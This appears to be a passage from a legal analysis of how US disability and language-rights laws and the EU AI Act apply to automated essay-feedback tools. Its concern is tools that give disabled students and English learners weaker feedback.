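Four US laws bear on feedback for these students, though none mentions it. One is IDEA, the main special education statute. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a student's programme under IDEA must be "appropriately ambitious in light of his circumstances". A tool that stops prompting a capable student for evidence works against that aim. But courts judge the programme as a whole, and comments on essays are a small part of it. Parents would probably achieve more by asking the IEP team to specify in writing that feedback may be shorter or plainer but must cover the same criteria than by going to court.

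Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bans disability discrimination by schools that receive federal money. It protects many disabled students who don't qualify for special education. Its regulations cover discrimination "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so buying software from a vendor doesn't remove the school's responsibility. In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected some courts' rule that students had to prove the school acted in bad faith or with gross misjudgment.

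Students seeking damages must still generally show intentional discrimination. Many courts find intent if officials knew a violation was likely and did nothing. A district that audits its tool, finds a problem and ignores it could be worse off legally than one that never looked. A district's lawyers may well raise this as a reason not to audit, though it is a poor one.

For English learners, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination, so showing only that a tool gives English learners worse feedback wouldn't be enough. The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 is a better fit because it requires "appropriate action to overcome language barriers". Under *Castañeda v. Pickard* (1981), courts ask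 whether a language programme rests on sound educational theory, whether the school carries it out properly, and whether it works once it has had enough time. A feedback tool that gives English learners little but spelling corrections would be hard to defend on the first question and perhaps the third.

Federal guidance on these duties has shrunk. In August 2025 the Education Department rescinded a 2015 letter explaining schools' obligations to English learners. According to Chalkbeat's *Trump administration rolls back pivotal guidance about educational rights of English learners* (2025), the government marked the letter rescinded without public notice, after laying off nearly all the department staff responsible for these students. The department told K-12 Dive that the letter was "not aligned" with the administration's priorities. In October 2026 the government declared seven more guidance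 documents unenforceable.

Schools can withhold the English learner label from a feedback tool, but, as Craven (2025) explains, they must still identify English learners and support them. Colorín Colorado's *Dear Colleague Letter* notes that the statutes and court decisions behind the 2015 letter are still in place, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *FAQ for Students Families and Community Leaders* (2025) stresses that the law has not changed.

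A July 2025 letter from the Education Department allows schools to spend federal grants on AI tools if they follow existing law. The letter encourages uses that are accessible and led by educators, but it sets no test for biased feedback.

No US court seems to have decided whether lower demands in automated feedback violate any of these laws. A judge would have to decide whether a district intends the different feedback a vendor's model gives to labeled students, and whether treating a student differently for being an English learner is national-origin discrimination. The student would also need evidence of harm, which is hard to get when the harm comes from criticism the student never received.

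### EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight on high-risk systems. In education, high-risk systems include those that evaluate learning outcomes or assess what level of education a student should receive. Most tools that only comment on drafts would probably not count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) separate formative evaluation, which helps students improve, from summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification. Under the draft, tools that provide feedback as part of everyday learning are not high-risk. A tool becomes high-risk if its output contributes to a final grade, such as a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports teachers use when deciding grades. A vendor could therefore change a product's legal status by adding a score that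 counts toward a final grade.

The draft treats support for disabled students in the same way. It excludes a learning companion that gives students with dyslexia text-to-speech, adjusted fonts and real-time feedback, as long as nobody uses it to determine grades or assess learning, but it includes systems that recommend special education placements. This distinction makes sense if the main danger is a single important decision, but it doesn't suit deficit framing, because a year of undemanding comments could affect a student's writing even if none of them led to a grade.

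Having a teacher approve the output doesn't change the classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Act's exceptions for minor tasks also don't cover a system on the high-risk list if it profiles individuals, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. A tool that builds a profile of a student's weaknesses and feeds into grades would have to comply.

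In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties for education systems until 2 December 2027. The guidelines are also unfinished. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. That version will not be binding. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court has not yet ruled on whether feedback of this kind is high-risk.

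EU data protection law already treats information about a disability as health data, which a school may process only on limited grounds. A European school therefore needs a legal justification to send a feedback tool information about a student's dyslexia, even if the tool is never classified as high-risk.
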